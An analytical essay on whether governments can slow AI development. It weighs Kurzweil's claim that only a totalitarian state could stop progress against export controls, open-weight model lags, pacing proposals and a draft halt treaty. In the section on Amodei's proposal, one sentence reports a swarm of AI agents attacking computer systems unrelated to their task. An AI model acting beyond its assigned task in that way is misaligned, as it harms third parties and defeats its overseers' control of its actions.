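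Some people are already looking for ways around restrictions. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, an American startup with about $30 million for research on embryo editing, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

### Do prohibitions only postpone?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, would expect these restraints to fail eventually. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he concludes that prohibitions "are in effect postponements." He collected every large-scale prohibition of a technology he could find from the past thousand years, counting only official bans by a nation, culture or religious group, and found about 40. A few early ones, such as Ming China's ban on ships of exploration, lasted for centuries, but later ones were shorter. A technology banned in one place usually thrived in another. In 1299, Florence forbade its bankers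 to use Arabic numerals in their accounts, while the rest of Italy eagerly adopted them.

The trend toward shorter bans is at least partly an illusion, because Kelly's chart includes only bans that have ended. A ban from 1950 could appear in his 2010 book only if it had lasted less than sixty years, while a ban from 1650 could have lasted up to 360. Recent bans would therefore look short on the chart even if bans were lasting as long as ever. Some of the durations are also uncertain. Kelly writes in the book that Japan outlawed guns for three centuries, but in *The Futility of Prohibition*, an essay version of the argument on The Technium, he gives one century.

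A deeper problem with Kelly's claim that a ban can only postpone a technology is that no evidence available at any given date could disprove it. He can count a ban that has ended as a postponement and say that one still in force has not ended yet. He does admit that it is much harder to say whether bans work while they last, which is usually what a government wants to know.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people often slow or give up valuable technologies. Most of her examples come from outside AI, including geoengineering, human cloning and gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population. She also describes how American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s. The infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide, which amounts to some 15 million over thirty years, though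 nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have saved.

Grace's best evidence against irresistible economic forces is the slow development of penicillin, which involved no restriction. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If a payoff that large attracted so little effort for eleven years, there's no guarantee that money and talent will quickly find a way around every obstacle.

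Grace presents the list as guesses and doesn't estimate how far each technology would otherwise have advanced. Many of the examples are delays, which Kelly would accept. Grace and Kelly differ mainly over how much a delay matters, and Grace is right to object to treating a temporary delay as no delay.

Kelly and Grace mostly count technologies, while Kurzweil, at least with stem cells, counts goals. If the goal is to replace damaged tissue, iPS cells do offer a way around the restrictions. Most people who might want cloning or embryo editing also have a legal alternative. Infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, and couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested. These substitutes leave few people with a strong reason to fight the bans, so a good alternative can help a restriction last.

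It also matters whether the benefits can cross a border. A scientist in Boston can use a discovery from Singapore, and a Spanish farmer can feed pigs on genetically modified soybeans from Brazil. But an Indian farmer cannot legally plant the modified eggplant that farmers grow across the border in Bangladesh. The restraint on heritable editing looks the most fragile of those that have lasted, because parents can travel, and one permissive country with a competent clinic might be enough to break it.

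## Could governments stop AI progress without a worldwide totalitarian state?

In chapter 8, Kurzweil writes that only a worldwide totalitarian system that gave up "the very idea of progress" could stop technologies like AI. Bans on cloning have lasted partly because few people want clones, whereas almost every company and army wants AI.

Kurzweil describes nanotechnology as a "myriad of projects" with different goals, so a government would have no single project to shut down. He also argues that anyone who stopped alone would suffer, because giving up technological advancement would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies, and nations." A ban would therefore have to bind everyone, and he thinks only a totalitarian state could enforce that.

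Kurzweil considers a worldwide totalitarian state unlikely because decentralized communication favors democracy. For example, he credits the defeat of the 1991 Soviet coup to fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers rather than to Boris Yeltsin standing on a tank.

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that progress would continue even if every government feared the outcome. He wrote that automation brings such a competitive advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

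Kurzweil's point about communication looks weaker now than when he made it. More than a billion people in China use an internet that their government censors and monitors. Kurzweil lists computer-assisted police surveillance among the protections society will need, and he notes that intelligence agencies already scan calls and messages for keywords. A government could use the same tools to enforce a ban on research.

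He also concludes too quickly that a worldwide ban would have to be totalitarian. Governments can agree to a ban by treaty and check each other's compliance, which he does not discuss in these passages.

### Kurzweil on the pause of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, used an open letter to ask all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's best model.

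Kurzweil did not sign. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (2023), he called the criterion "too vague to be practical" and pointed to "a serious coordination problem," because those who paused might fall far behind companies or nations that did not. He wanted to address the safety concerns in a "more tailored way" that would not delay work in medicine, education and energy.

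This is a milder version of the "economic suicide" argument, without the totalitarian state. It is also easier to answer, because it describes a coordination problem, which goes away if everyone coordinates.

A year later, Kurzweil (2024) repeated part of the argument in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an extract adapted from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He wrote that it is "very difficult to usefully restrict" any fundamental AI capability. He expected military powers to race for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He also doubted that anyone would want their own side to obey a ban on autonomous weapons while an enemy ignored it.

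But Kurzweil found it encouraging that 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and that the European Union had passed its AI Act. He wrote that early regulation would contain mistakes and that the key question was how quickly policymakers could learn. Their speed of learning would hardly matter if regulation had no effect.

### How few companies can train a frontier model

Kurzweil's phrase "myriad of projects" fairly describes AI research as a whole, but not the development of frontier models. Training one takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, in data centers that can use as much electricity as a city. Only a handful of companies can afford this, nearly all of them American or Chinese. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells.

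Regulators would therefore have to deal with only a few companies. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down, and that setting up the rules would take little time.

The law of accelerating returns is a good reason to doubt that this will last. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, and better chips and methods together halve that number every year. After ten years, about ten chips would be enough. A limit on large data centers would then no longer prevent anyone from training the model, unless the limit had also slowed the improvement of chips and methods. Governments also cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, once people have copies.

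### What the chip export controls did

In October 2022, the United States began using its position in the chip industry to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800, a chip with slower connections that complied with the original rules. Chinese developers responded to the restrictions much as Kurzweil would have predicted. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024, and its engineers wrote special code to make up for the slow connections. The company estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

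Other chips reached China illegally. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers that contain the company's chips.

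These ways around the controls did not fully replace legal access. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but had gone back to Nvidia's after repeated failures. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less computation for training than the leading companies.

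Even so, the gap did not grow large. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought the model could narrow the American lead within "weeks."

Kimi K3 doesn't show that the controls failed, because nobody knows how good it would have been if Moonshot could have bought any chips it liked. The controls also kept changing. Washington blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and let sales resume that summer. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200. The controls probably delayed Chinese developers, but there is no good estimate of how much.

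### How much one country's halt would delay everyone

Competition limits how long one country can delay a technology by halting alone. Suppose American companies would reach some capability L months before an independent foreign rival. If the United States halts for d months, its companies get there d months late, but the rival stays on schedule, so the world gets the capability later by d or L months, whichever is smaller. If a treaty makes both countries halt for d months, the delay is the full d months.

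*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides a rough value for L. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first matched its benchmark score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

With L at about three months, a six-week American halt would delay the world by up to six weeks. A six-month halt would delay it by only three months and leave American companies three months behind. A two-year American halt would also delay the world by only three months, but if it bound everyone, the delay could be two years. Kurzweil's objection to the 2023 pause is therefore a strong argument against a long halt by one country, but it doesn't apply to a halt that binds every serious competitor.

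The value of L is uncertain. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it came out on November 4, and its lag then grew by a day each day. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a somewhat longer lag, citing Mozilla. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) objects to using a single set of benchmarks for models from different years, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

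A bigger weakness is the assumption that the rival is independent. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. If American companies stopped, their rivals would have no better model to copy and might slow down too. A long halt could then delay AI progress worldwide by more than L. The delay could also be shorter than the formula gives if, for instance, researchers moved to the rival or continued with smaller experiments at home.

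Export controls also affect L. If they hold a rival back, they give the leading country more time to be careful. One kind of regulation can therefore make another more effective, a possibility Kurzweil did not consider.

### Proposals to slow AI down

Most recent proposals would slow AI development or attach conditions to it. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatures. They agreed with Kurzweil that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But they concluded that the US government should support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

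Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a plan in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He wanted outside evaluators in each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, but he believes an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk.

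In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. It calls for risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. It still describes a stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable."

Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None of them is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding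 federal safety standards.

The European Union already regulates AI, but its AI Act mostly sets conditions for developing and using the technology rather than limiting how fast it advances. Since August 2025, the act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report incidents. Stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due in August 2026. In November 2025, after companies lobbied for more time and with the technical standards unfinished, the European Commission proposed postponing these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

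Some of the slowing so far is voluntary, so it is not evidence about regulation. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

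A waiting period for each new AI model slows progress more than a single postponement, because it lowers the growth rate instead of only causing one delay. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days and 60-day waits by 126. The delays are this short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

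If only American companies observed the 60-day wait, a delay of 126 days would exceed their 93-day lead. Amodei's extra year or two would therefore require a much longer lead or an agreement with China. Lifland similarly thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

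### Whether governments should regulate AI

In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), University of Wisconsin computer scientist Bill Hibbard points out that Kurzweil's reply on regulation considers only whether rules will slow technology. It avoids the question of whether AI should have rules.

Hibbard thought AI should be regulated. Without regulation, he argued, it would extend military and economic competition until the differences in intelligence between people exceeded those between people and their pets. He thought the public should have a chance to decide whether it wanted this. Kurzweil had written that AI would reflect our values "because it will be us." Hibbard expected "us" to mean the wealthy and powerful first.

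He also compared AI with nuclear weapons. People build and control those too, yet nobody wants to leave them to the open market, as Kurzweil recommends for AI. The comparison is stronger now than it was in 2005. Building a bomb takes rare materials and huge factories, while an AI researcher in 2005 seemed to need only a computer and a good idea. Frontier AI now requires huge facilities too.

President Trump opposes slowing AI because he says the United States must not lose. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told journalists in September that whoever wins with AI wins. China's government also dismissed the CEOs' call as fear-mongering, according to *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"* (Wilkins, 2026). Trump's argument has some force against a long American halt, because the American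 lead is short. It is much weaker against a treaty that also binds China, although Beijing's reaction suggests that such a treaty would be hard to get.

Other critics suspect the companies of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford audits that might ruin a small one, and a limit on the pace of AI development could protect whoever is ahead when it starts. That is a reason to write the rules carefully and exempt small developers, but it does not show that the danger is invented.

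### What it would take to enforce a halt

A smaller group wants to stop. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, said in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026) that superintelligence is not inevitable and that governments should impose moratoriums. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says that Amodei offers to slow from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour when the driver needs to stop.

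The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that describes how a halt led by the United States and China would work. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of outside researchers' estimate for GPT-4. They would also move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor.

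Sixteen chips fit in two servers, so the inspectors would have to look well beyond the giant data centers. But inspections like these would not be totalitarian. Most people would never meet an inspector, just as most people never meet the inspectors who visit chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nearly every country has joined that treaty, including many democracies, and its members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. The New START treaty let American and Russian inspectors visit each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. These visits began in 2011, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

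The draft treaty's limits on research are closer to what Kurzweil feared. The treaty would ban some work on more efficient training methods, because such work would eventually make small clusters dangerous. Enforcing this would mean controlling what scientists publish and what they study, perhaps on their own laptops. Democracies have done this in narrow fields. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even if a private citizen works it out. This secrecy has not always held. In 1979, the US government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but gave up after another publication printed similar material.

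Some arms control agreements have also failed, and a halt to AI could fail in similar ways. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons program in history. Needing a large data center would make a secret AI project easier to spot, but detection would become much harder once such projects no longer needed one.

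Kurzweil's "worldwide" condition is therefore a more serious obstacle than his "totalitarian" one, at least for the next several years. A halt would need the United States, China and the countries that supply the chips to agree, and to keep agreeing as training became cheaper. The United States and China have barely started. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that the United States will propose a system through which it and China would warn each other about AI incidents. The system would not require either country to slow down or to let inspectors into its data centers.
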